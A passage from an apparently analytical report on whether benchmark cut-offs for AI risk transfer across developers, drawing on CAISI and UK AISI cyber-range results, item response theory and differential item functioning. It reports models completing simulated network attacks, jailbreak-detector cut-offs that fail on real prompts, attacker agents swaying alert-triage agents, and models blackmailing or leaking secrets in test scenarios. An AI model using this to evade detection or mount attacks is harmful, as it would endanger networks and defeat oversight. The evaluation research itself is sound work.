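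Ho and colleagues tested how well the index predicts something outside the benchmarks by comparing it with time horizons, which measure how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model starts to fail at it. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the typical single benchmark explained 62%. This is good evidence that combining benchmarks helps. But they checked the relation on a random 40% of the models, not on developers left out of the fit, so the result does not show how well the index would predict time horizons for a new developer's models.

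The formula also has no term for the developer, so two models with the same capability should get the same score on any benchmark, whoever made them. But Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. A cut-off for coding ability based on the general index would be too lenient on some of Anthropic's models. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

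### A separate index for cyber ability

A general index is a poor basis for a cyber cut-off because its benchmarks include almost no hacking. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate Cyber ECI. Epoch AI first refits the whole index with 34 cyber benchmarks added, then holds every benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. This method makes cyber scores rise at the same overall pace as general ones, so the Cyber ECI can show that one model has jumped ahead, but not whether hacking ability has grown faster than general ability over the years.

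In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* used an early version, with about fifteen benchmarks, to examine Anthropic's claims about its Mythos Preview model. It put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The Mythos Preview estimate is for the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. An earlier internal version was very close to GPT-5.5, and people who compared the two models sometimes disagreed because they had looked at different versions of Mythos Preview.

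Most of the results count one attempt per task, but Anthropic's figures for smart contracts allow eight attempts and OpenAI's for its ranges allow 16. This is a problem only if the number differs between models on the same benchmark, because when every model gets the same number, the fit just treats the benchmark as easier. A more basic problem is that some benchmarks may have results for only one developer's models. Those benchmarks help rank that developer's models against each other, but they don't help link them to other developers' models.

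### Watching for faster progress

Anthropic (2026) used its own version of the index in its system card for Mythos Preview, the report that accompanied the model, to check whether AI progress was speeding up. A speedup could be a sign that AI had started to do much of the research. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of outside notes on the system card, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

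Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores up to a chosen model and another to the scores after it, then divided the second slope by the first. A ratio above 1 means progress has sped up. The ratio doesn't depend on where the scale starts or on the size of its units, so it avoids some of the difficulty of comparing one company's index with another's. It does depend on which model is chosen as the break, and *Overview*, from the same notes, reports ratios between 1.86 and 4.3 for different choices. Anthropic attributed the speed-up to human research rather than research by AI, but that can't be determined from the ratio alone. The company later placed Claude Opus 4.7 about one point above the earlier trend, within the error, compared with almost six points for Mythos Preview. The earlier trend rose by about 14 points a year, so six points are roughly five months of progress.

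### CAISI's scale and DeepSeek V4

CAISI, the US government body, applies the simplest version of IRT to individual tasks and converts the result into points, with 400 points for a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. It used this scale in April 2026 to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some of the results that CAISI (2026) published were:

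| | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall scale | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on the scale, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, the predicted success rate is 93% for GPT-5.5 and about 76% for Opus 4.6.

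CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out roughly eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. There are good reasons to trust CAISI's comparison over DeepSeek's. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them, including PortBench, were non-public, so the model is much less likely to have been trained on the answers. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's result on one science benchmark to make sure it was running the model correctly.

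The eight-month figure is still open to objections. CAISI weighted five fields equally, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was well behind Opus 4.6 in hacking and software engineering but slightly ahead on FrontierScience and the mathematics test. Giving more weight to science and mathematics would have produced a shorter lag. Hacking counted for a fifth of the total but rested on a single benchmark, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on it from a subset of the tasks. Outsiders can't check PortBench without access to it. CAISI also gave every model the same standard agent software and token budgets, which makes the comparison fair but may not show what each model can do at its best. It acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for reasons of this kind. CAISI is also part of a government that is competing with China in AI, which makes independent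 replication more valuable.

The length of the lag matters less for a capability threshold than it seems. OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, and if equal overall ability meant equal biological risk, a model at GPT-5's level would deserve the same precaution, however old GPT-5 was. A regulator who relied on the overall scale could also easily underestimate DeepSeek V4 Pro in biology, since it did slightly better on FrontierScience than a model 199 points above it on that scale. FrontierScience is only a rough guide, because it also covers physics and chemistry. CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2 gave cyber ability its own section, and the joint test of Kimi K3 used a scale for cyber ability alone.

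CAISI's formula gives every task the same slope, which is surely a simplification. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) provide some evidence in its favour. They gave about 100 language models the same questions in several languages. On a mathematics test in 11 languages, the ranking of questions by difficulty agreed moderately well between languages (0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the ranking by slope agreed much less (0.19). If slopes are also unstable between model families, leaving them out may do little harm. But changing a question's language isn't the same as changing a model's developer, so this evidence is only suggestive.

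### Testing whether tasks are equally hard for every family

Linking assumes that a task is equally hard for equally able models of every family:

P(solves item | *θ*, family) = P(solves item | *θ*)

Psychologists call this measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes it as necessary for valid comparisons between populations. A test item violates invariance if it is harder for one model family than for equally able models from another. This is called differential item functioning (DIF).

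The usual check is the Mantel–Haenszel test. Testers sort models into bands with similar total scores, then compare the two families' success on one item within each band. For example:

| Total score | Source models that solved the item | Target models that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower band | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Higher band | 16 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The test combines the bands into a single odds ratio:

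odds ratio = sum of (source solved × target failed / *n*) / sum of (source failed × target solved / *n*)

where *n* is the number of models in the band. Here it is (12 × 12/40 + 16 × 7/40) / (8 × 8/40 + 4 × 13/40), or 2.2. Source models have about twice the odds of solving this item that target models with similar total scores have.

Testing specialists sort such differences by size. According to *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026), if the reference group has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, a moderate difference starts where the other group's chance is about 39%, and a large one where it is about 35%. These correspond to odds ratios of 1.53 and 1.89, so an odds ratio of 2.2 counts as large. But even with 80 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 5.7, which includes 1, so the difference isn't statistically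 significant. Under the rules in *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), a difference that isn't significant is classed as "negligible". With each developer's handful of frontier models, a test would put almost any item in that class, so a regulator shouldn't take the label as evidence that the model families are alike.

IRT can become unreliable with few models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 combinations of models, benchmarks and estimation methods. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities were unevenly spread.

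DIF tests also can't detect training that makes every item on a capability test easier by the same amount, however much data there is. Such training raises the family's total scores, so the DIF test compares its models with abler ones from the other family. No item stands out, and the extra points look like ability. DIF tests can find a few leaked or practised tasks among many clean ones, but giving every family the same extra training, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, deals better with practice that helps equally with the whole test.

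### How often tasks favour one family

There are enough open-weight models to test for DIF properly. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed 1,000 of them on the 14,042 questions of the MMLU benchmark. Using Llama models as the reference, they found moderate or large DIF on 30.2% of the questions for Yi models, 42.9% for Mixtral models and 44.9% for Solar models. The exact percentages call for some caution because many of the 1,000 models were closely related, with only 50 distinct combinations of base family and size.

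Differential item functioning (DIF) on individual questions needn't matter much, since questions that favour one family can cancel out questions that favour another. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) tested this on five benchmarks with Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models. It kept the half of each benchmark's questions that differed least between families after adjusting for ability, then used those questions to score models that had played no part in selecting them. The overall rankings barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.95.

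The order of models with close scores was much less stable. Zheng and Yang looked at pairs of models from different families whose full scores were within one percentage point. On four of the five benchmarks, between 31% and 47% of these pairs swapped places under the new scoring. Scoring on random sets of items of the same length and mix reversed only 11% to 25%. On the fifth benchmark there was no difference. No family gained on every benchmark, so a regulator couldn't fix the problem by subtracting a few points from the scores of all models in one family, such as Qwen.

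The choice of test questions is a serious problem for cut-offs when a score is close to the line. Suppose a regulator set a cut-off of 60 using only one developer's models, and another developer's model scores 60.5. A different set of questions might have put that model below 60. A score of 75 is much safer to treat as above the cut-off.

Zheng and Yang don't claim that the remaining items measure ability better. A family may do badly on some items because it lacks a skill, and removing those items would hide a difference that matters. On the three benchmarks that group their items by subject or task, some groups favoured or disadvantaged particular families, and the strongest of these effects kept their direction on other models in 58 of 60 checks. But when Zheng and Yang compared family-dependent items with others of similar difficulty from the same group, they found no reliable difference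 in content, so it remains unclear why those items depend on the family. To link scales across languages, Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least, then tested the remaining items one by one. This practical compromise could also work for model families, but it assumes that the most stable items are trustworthy, which would be wrong if a developer had trained its models on all of them.

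### One general ability and a weaker second one

If models differed only in general ability, a single scale would be enough. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* checked this with principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first component accounted for about half the variation. It looks like general capability because it gave positive and fairly similar weights to benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and other fields.

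The second component was weaker and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they did well at operating a computer or working as an agent, and badly at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and versions of GPT-4o. Two models with equal general scores could therefore differ in agentic skill, which is probably closer than the general score to what a long cyberattack requires.

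Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may work on many separate abilities at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same either way, but the difference matters for thresholds because, if the abilities are separate, a model could have a high general score and little hacking skill if its developer hasn't worked on hacking, or the reverse.

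Some of the general component may also reflect only models' size and age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in one large set of benchmark results appeared to be mainly a proxy for model size. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warned that models from very different years will rank in similar order on almost any test. A regulator usually has to compare recent, large models with each other, and the general component may be much less informative for that comparison.

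A larger study from September 2026, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues), seemed at first to support a single scale. It collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks meant to measure different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked models as similarly as two benchmarks of the same capability did. Treating knowledge and reasoning as separate abilities barely improved predictions of which items a model would solve.

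But Desai and colleagues left out tasks with more than one exchange between user and model, to reduce computation. That excludes cyber ranges and most agentic work, where Epoch AI found the difference between Claude and OpenAI models. The two results are compatible because a single scale may work well for short questions and less well for long tasks.

The study also found that, across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Benchmarks on which a language model judges free-form answers tended to agree with each other. A common scale built mostly from multiple-choice questions might therefore poorly predict how models perform on tests that require them to act.

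### Why medical laboratories use different cut-offs

Medical laboratories have had similar trouble with blood tests from different manufacturers. Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a protein whose level tends to rise with prostate cancer. For years, a common cut-off for further examination was 4.0 nanograms per millilitre, on tests calibrated to Hybritech's standard. Tests calibrated to the World Health Organization's standard give readings more than 20% lower, so the matching cut-off is about 3.1. A hospital that changed tests but kept the 4.0 cut-off would miss men with readings between 3.1 and 4.0.

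PSA is the easier case because a conversion factor roughly works. It works less well for individual patients, since PSA circulates in more than one form and some tests detect one form more strongly than another. Two tests can therefore match on average but give different results for a particular man, which is the laboratory equivalent of DIF.

Troponin, a protein that heart muscle releases when it is damaged, is harder. Some manufacturers measure troponin T and others troponin I, which are different molecules. European guidelines for patients with suspected heart attacks treat a first reading as high at 52 nanograms per litre or above on Roche's troponin T test, 64 on Abbott's troponin I test and 120 on Siemens's Centaur troponin I test. The last two tests measure the same molecule, yet one cut-off is almost twice the other. Researchers set each cut-off by following patients who had taken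 that manufacturer's test, rather than by converting it from another test's cut-off.

The comparison with blood tests fits benchmarks better than it fits model families. A tester can give one model two benchmarks, just as a laboratory can run one blood sample on two machines. But nobody can obtain a Claude model and a GLM model that are known to have the same ability, so testers have to estimate ability from the same items whose fairness they are checking. When a family looks unusual, this makes it more attractive to do what medicine did with troponin and set a separate cut-off based on outcomes.

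### Equal ability and unequal risk

If the linking worked perfectly, two developers' models that both had a cyber ability of 150 would have the same expected score on every benchmark in the index. One might still complete a full attack on a range in 20% of its runs and the other in 40%, because the second is better at keeping track of a long plan. The IRT formula allows this because it describes only the items that went into the scale. Adding ranges to the scale would help, but it would mean running the expensive test that the scale was meant to replace.

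An ability score also leaves out what a model is willing to do. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried to build similar scales for safe behaviour, using 192 models and eight benchmarks. A single safety factor explained only 47% of the variation between models and fitted the data poorly. Three factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. There is therefore no obvious single safety score to subtract from a capability score.

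Doctors face the same gap even when two laboratories use identical troponin tests. A patient having a heart attack can have the same reading as one with chronic kidney disease, whose troponin may have been high for months. Doctors repeat the test after an hour or more to see whether the level is changing. The nearest equivalent for a model from a new family is to run it on the range.

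## What cross-developer tests have found so far

To find out whether a threshold carries over, testers would take models from two families that score the same on a cheap test and compare how well they do on the reference outcome. Most published results close to this are about cybersecurity, where a cyber range is cheap to run once it is built.

### Equal on short tasks, unequal on ranges

The UK institute's July 2026 comparison is the closest to such a test. Its 70 short tasks have four levels of difficulty: 18 need only a technical background, 25 are for people with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 for people with three to ten years, and eight for people with more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and that DeepSeek V4-Pro scored about the same as the older Opus 4.5.

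On The Last Ones, where each model got 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens, both Chinese models did worse than the Claude models they had matched on the short tasks. GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was never among the best models at hacking. Results on AISI's other ranges were broadly similar. A cut-off set on the short tasks using Claude models would therefore have overstated how far both Chinese models could get in a long attack.

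The paired models may have been less equal on the short tasks than they looked. Only eight of the tasks are at expert level, and those are probably the most informative about how a model would do in a long attack. If a model either always solves a task or never does, a score of 50% on eight tasks has a standard error of 18 percentage points. GLM-5.2 could therefore be noticeably weaker than Opus 4.6 at this level without AISI being able to detect the difference. The token limit is a smaller concern, because AISI found the same closest matches when it allowed 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks.

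The range results are also less solid than ten runs might suggest, because an attack on a range is a chain of steps and a single obstacle can stop every run at about the same place. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, so its stall at step 11 could be due to one missing skill. If the builders had put the same obstacle at step 25, the gap between the two models would have looked small. Similar results on other ranges count against this explanation, but AISI has only a few and is cautious about what they show. AISI also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates the open-weight models. Refusals probably don't explain the gap, since DeepSeek V4-Pro refused short tasks only occasionally and AISI got round this by trying again.

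Runs with equal token budgets also differ widely in price. At the developers' list prices, a full run cost about $85 for either Opus model, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. If each run independently had a 1% chance of completing the attack, there would be a 51% chance that at least one of the 71 succeeded. DeepSeek V4-Pro may therefore be at least as effective for the same money, even though it is clearly the weaker attacker in a single run.

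### Results on The Last Ones

In The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a simulated company network and has to steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and taking software apart to see how it works. The figures below come from UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and from its joint report with CAISI on Kimi K3. Each model had 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens. A dash means that AISI plotted the average without stating it. The last column is a 95% confidence interval for the chance of completing the attack, calculated from the number of runs that completed it.

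| Model | Developer | Average steps | Complete attacks | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 16 | 0 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | Anthropic | 22 | 3 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Anthropic | – | 6 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | – | 3 | 7–65% |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | 11 | None reported | – |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 17 | 1 | 0.3–45% |

GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview had similar scores on AISI's short tasks, and Mythos Preview completed the range twice as often. But each model had only ten runs on the range, which is far too few to show a difference. If both had the same 45% chance of success, a gap of at least three completions would occur about a quarter of the time. AISI would need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

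Even if the gap between GPT-5.5 and the newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview is real, it may not reflect a difference between model families. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs, the same number as GPT-5.5, so Anthropic's two versions differ from each other as much as the newer one differs from GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, while the first version never completed it.

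The similar short-task scores are weak evidence that the models are equally capable, because the tasks had become too easy, and models that solve nearly every task score about the same even if their abilities differ. On the six longest of these tasks, which AISI estimates would each take an expert at least eight hours, the newer Mythos Preview succeeded every time. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and also on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

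Kimi K3's results are easier to interpret. In the joint report, the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps on the range, and the best two completed it in 6 and 7 of their 10 runs, against 1 for Kimi K3. If Kimi K3 and the better of these two were equally likely to succeed, a gap that large would occur only about 1% of the time, so Kimi K3 is very likely weaker. This isn't evidence of a family effect, though, because Kimi K3 also did much worse on ExploitBench, a cheaper test based on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. According to The Decoder's report on the same tests, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, and the leading US models averaged 76%. The order was the same on the range, where they averaged 11, 17 and 28.5 steps.

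The order of the models held across the two tests, but a cut-off based on ExploitBench might not have. Kimi K3 never built a full exploit, one that runs the attacker's own code, on ExploitBench, yet it completed the whole attack on The Last Ones, a test version of a company network, in one run. A regulator who assumed that a model must be able to build a full exploit to take over a company network would have wrongly cleared it. Kimi K3 probably succeeded because the builders of The Last Ones deliberately included weaknesses, so an attacker doesn't need anything as difficult as a new browser exploit. Real networks often have similar weaknesses.

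The cut-off that Anterola and colleagues proposed, any completion of the range The Last Ones, would have caught Kimi K3. It would have missed GLM-5.2, which failed all ten of its runs, but that may have been chance, since a model with a 10% chance of success per run fails ten times in a row 35% of the time. A large advantage of a cut-off based on the range is that it requires no assumptions about model families. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. UK AISI and CAISI reached almost the same conclusion about Kimi K3 in July, based on one completion, compared with three for the first Mythos Preview.

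All these results are for one token budget. AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, and it found that recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so the gaps between developers might be quite different at a billion tokens.

### Two cyber benchmarks that disagree about developers

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains a stronger hint of a family effect. It gives four models' scores on two cyber benchmarks. CTF-Archive is a set of hacking puzzles, each with a hidden "flag" to find. ExploitBench is harder and closer to real work. For ExploitBench, CAISI awards points for 16 signs of progress, from crashing the program to running code on it, and reports the percentage each model achieved. The margins are standard errors.

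| Model | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| Mythos Preview | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 38.1 ± 1.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 21.4 ± 0.9 |

For a given puzzle score, Anthropic's models are better at writing exploits than OpenAI's. Mythos Preview is about equal to GPT-5.5 on the puzzles but far ahead on exploits. Opus 4.8 is about equal to GPT-5.5 on exploits, even though it scores far lower on the puzzles.

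We can turn this into a small test of carry-over by treating the puzzles as the cheap test and ExploitBench as the outcome. A straight line through Anthropic's two models gives

log-odds of ExploitBench score = −0.42 + 1.09 × log-odds of CTF-Archive score

This predicts 63% for GPT-5.5, which actually scored 41%, and 29% for GLM-5.2, which scored 21%. The error for GLM-5.2 could be noise, but the one for GPT-5.5 is about four times its standard error. Someone who had set a cut-off on the puzzles using only Claude models would have thought GPT-5.5 much better at writing exploits than it was.

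This evidence is suggestive at best. A line drawn through two points always fits them perfectly, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic's own models scatter around it, and a third Claude model might have fallen just as far from it. There is only one OpenAI model, and ExploitBench is still a benchmark. CAISI switched off the companies' external filters but not the models' own training to refuse, which could have lowered GPT-5.5's score more than the Claude models' scores. Scores also vary with the set-up. GLM-5.2 got 21% in this assessment and 24% in the joint report later that month.

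The choice of agent software, which lets a model run commands and use tools, can make such comparisons still harder to interpret. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models from six developers on the same ranges with a limit of 500 rounds. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex, Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code and Qwen 3.7 Max in Qwen Code, while Opus 4.7, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4-Pro all ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. This setup is realistic, since an attacker would probably choose the software that suits the model. But if GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 get different results, readers can't tell whether the model or the software caused the difference. Even the three models run in Claude Code can't be compared on equal terms, because Anthropic designed it for its own models.

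### When every model passes the old test

By late 2026 several of these tests had become too easy for the strongest models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. AISI had built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 out of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth.

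With 11 or 12 successes and no failures, both models very likely have a success rate above 70% on this range. But a set-up error gave them more starting access than AISI intended, and it is unknown how well they would have done without it. The network also had no active defenders.

All three models come from OpenAI, so this isn't yet a cross-developer test. AISI expects to test other developers' models. If it corrects the error before testing them, those models will face a harder task than OpenAI's did, and a lower completion rate could be mistaken for a difference between model families. To avoid this, AISI would have to either keep the error or run the OpenAI models again.

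GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra solved it every time, but their scores on short tasks were much closer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average score rose from 94% to 100% on short network-attack tasks, and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Even if model family makes no difference, these results don't show whether a Google or Zhipu model that scored 97% on such tasks could solve Zero Energy.

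An old cut-off still holds after models reach the test's maximum score. A model that completes The Last Ones can still do what Anterola and colleagues were worried about, whichever developer made it. But the test can't be used to set a higher cut-off, because a slightly dangerous model and a very dangerous one can both get the maximum score. Testers who compare two developers' models at that ceiling may mistake a result of the test being too easy for a family effect, or miss a real family effect.

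Models score further below the maximum on some skills, such as evading detection, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52% on Irregular's tasks. Zero Energy, a range without active defenders, hardly tests this skill, so it can't show whether limited skill at evasion would hold GPT-6 Astra back in a real attack. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

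### Results from outside cybersecurity

Developers' models differ most clearly in how they behave, which isn't the same as what they can do. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared capability with safety in 41 models from 12 organisations. It measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. One safety score was how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in invented situations. The other was how safely it answered forbidden requests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

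Across all the models, more capable ones did slightly worse on blackmail and leaks (a rank correlation of −0.16) and somewhat better on jailbreaks (0.34). Within single organisations, the correlation was positive for some and negative for others. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, as measured by knowledge scores, the organisation that made a model accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leaks score and more than half in the jailbreak score.

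This kind of pattern would make a risk predictor fail. But differences between developers are expected here, because they choose how much to train their models to refuse. Nobody makes a similar choice about how far a given hacking skill will take a model through a network. Each organisation also contributed only a few models, and knowledge tests may miss the skills a model needs to act as an agent. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the developer caused the differences.

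Their study also shows why it is risky to read much into a handful of models. In an early sample of seven, scores on two safety benchmarks appeared to have a strong negative correlation, at −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Most of the cyber comparisons above involve fewer than seven models.

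A second study found that a cut-off set on one kind of prompt can miss its target badly on another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak inside a language model. They used 200 curated prompts to set each detector's cut-off so that it would raise false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts. They then tested the detectors on prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, raised false alarms on 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on the language model. On a second set of real prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. With only 200 prompts to set the cut-off, chance could explain rates up to about 9%, but most were higher.

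Tehabsim and colleagues changed only the prompts and kept the language models the same, so their study did not test a shift between model families. They set a separate cut-off for each model and never applied it to another. Their results do show how much detection can depend on the exact cut-off. For one kind of jailbreak against Llama 2, the detector caught 11% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Most of the attacks scored in a narrow band just below the cut-off. If the scores of a new family's models cluster in the same way, a small error in the scale could determine whether a regulator catches nearly all of those models or hardly any.

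Resetting the cut-off on real prompts reduced MTK's false alarms to between 3% and 5%, but the average share of attacks it caught on Llama 2 fell from 97% to 57%. The detector's good results on curated prompts had depended partly on a cut-off that was too low for real use. Cut-offs moved between the two sets of real prompts held up better than those from the curated set. This fits experience in medicine, where a predictor does best in a setting like the one it was developed in.

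The third study set out to test a predictor on other model families and couldn't. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, had 12 copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B decide whether to dismiss a security alert or pass it on to a human. Each copy remembered the choices of its last five partners. The researchers first recorded how likely a copy was to dismiss the alert after seeing *d* dismissals among those five, which they called *g*(*d*). They then replaced some copies with attackers that always dismissed the alert. If *k* of the 12 are attackers and the honest copies dismiss with probability *m*, the chance that a remembered choice is a dismissal is about

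*φ* = ((12 − *k*) × *m* + *k*) / 12

The forecast is the value of *m* that reproduces itself:

*m* = sum over *d* of P(*d* dismissals out of 5, given *φ*) × *g*(*d*)

The forecasts were 59.9% with two attackers, 65.4% with four and 68.0% with five, and the measured rates were 60.6%, 65.8% and 68.5%. Every forecast was within 0.7 percentage points of the measured rate, though Magistrali and Shani point out that guessing 65% every time would also have met their target of being within five points.

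Before trying the method on another family, they required at least one version of the alert on which the new model's answer was uncertain. The six versions gave steadily stronger evidence that the alert was harmless. Two Qwen models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 all failed this check. The Qwen models almost never dismissed the first two versions and almost always dismissed the other four. Without variation in the answers, the predictor had nothing to predict. They excluded a Mistral model even earlier because it splits the answer words into tokens in a way that the measurement couldn't handle.

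The failed checks show that a test which spreads out one family's answers can leave another family's answers all at one end. They don't show whether the predictor works on other families, or that Qwen or Phi would resist the attackers. The check took few resources, and anyone planning to validate a cut-off on a new family could repeat it. If all the family's models score near 0% or 100% on the short tasks, running them on the range won't reveal how the two tests are related.

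### How strong is the case for a family effect?

The case for applying one developer's cut-offs to another's models starts with the cyber results. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the leading US models rank in the same order on ExploitBench and on the cyber range The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for a third of the range, and where it fell short, it still matched a Claude model only about three months older. That error is small compared with the jump between two versions of Mythos Preview. Both of AISI's mismatches overstated the risk, since the Chinese models looked more dangerous on the short tasks than they were on the range.

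Both of those mismatches went in the same direction, and other tests also support a family effect. AISI's other ranges gave broadly similar results, and in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 solved none of the multi-stage attacks, on which Opus 4.6 did better. The two benchmarks in CAISI's assessment also show a difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, which can't be explained by Chinese developers copying American models or training for popular benchmarks. Kimi K3 completed an entire attack without a single full exploit, so the error can also go in the dangerous direction.

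Short cyber tasks seem more likely than not to overstate how far some open-weight models get in long attacks. It is much less clear that the developer is the reason. The two models that fell short are both Chinese, open-weight and cheap to run, and AISI may have got weaker performance from both than their makers could. If both were also trained on the same American models' outputs, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The range results show no difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, but with ten runs per model, the tests could have missed even a large one.

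Some of the most important comparisons have not been made yet. Nobody has published a test that fixes a predictor on one developer's models and then checks its probabilities against another developer's results on a cyber range. Nobody has run enough models from each of several families to separate differences between developers from differences among one developer's own models. AISI plans ranges with active defences, but the published cross-developer results come from networks without them. There is even less evidence in biology, because no uplift trial has compared models from different developers that had the same benchmark score.

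AISI could start on the first of these with data it already has. Its reports mention at least 13 models tested on The Last Ones: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI and one each from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Most never completed the attack, so AISI would have to use the number of steps completed as the outcome. It could fit the relation between short-task scores and steps on Anthropic's five models, then check how far the same fit's predictions are off for OpenAI's five.

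## Correcting the average level of predicted risk

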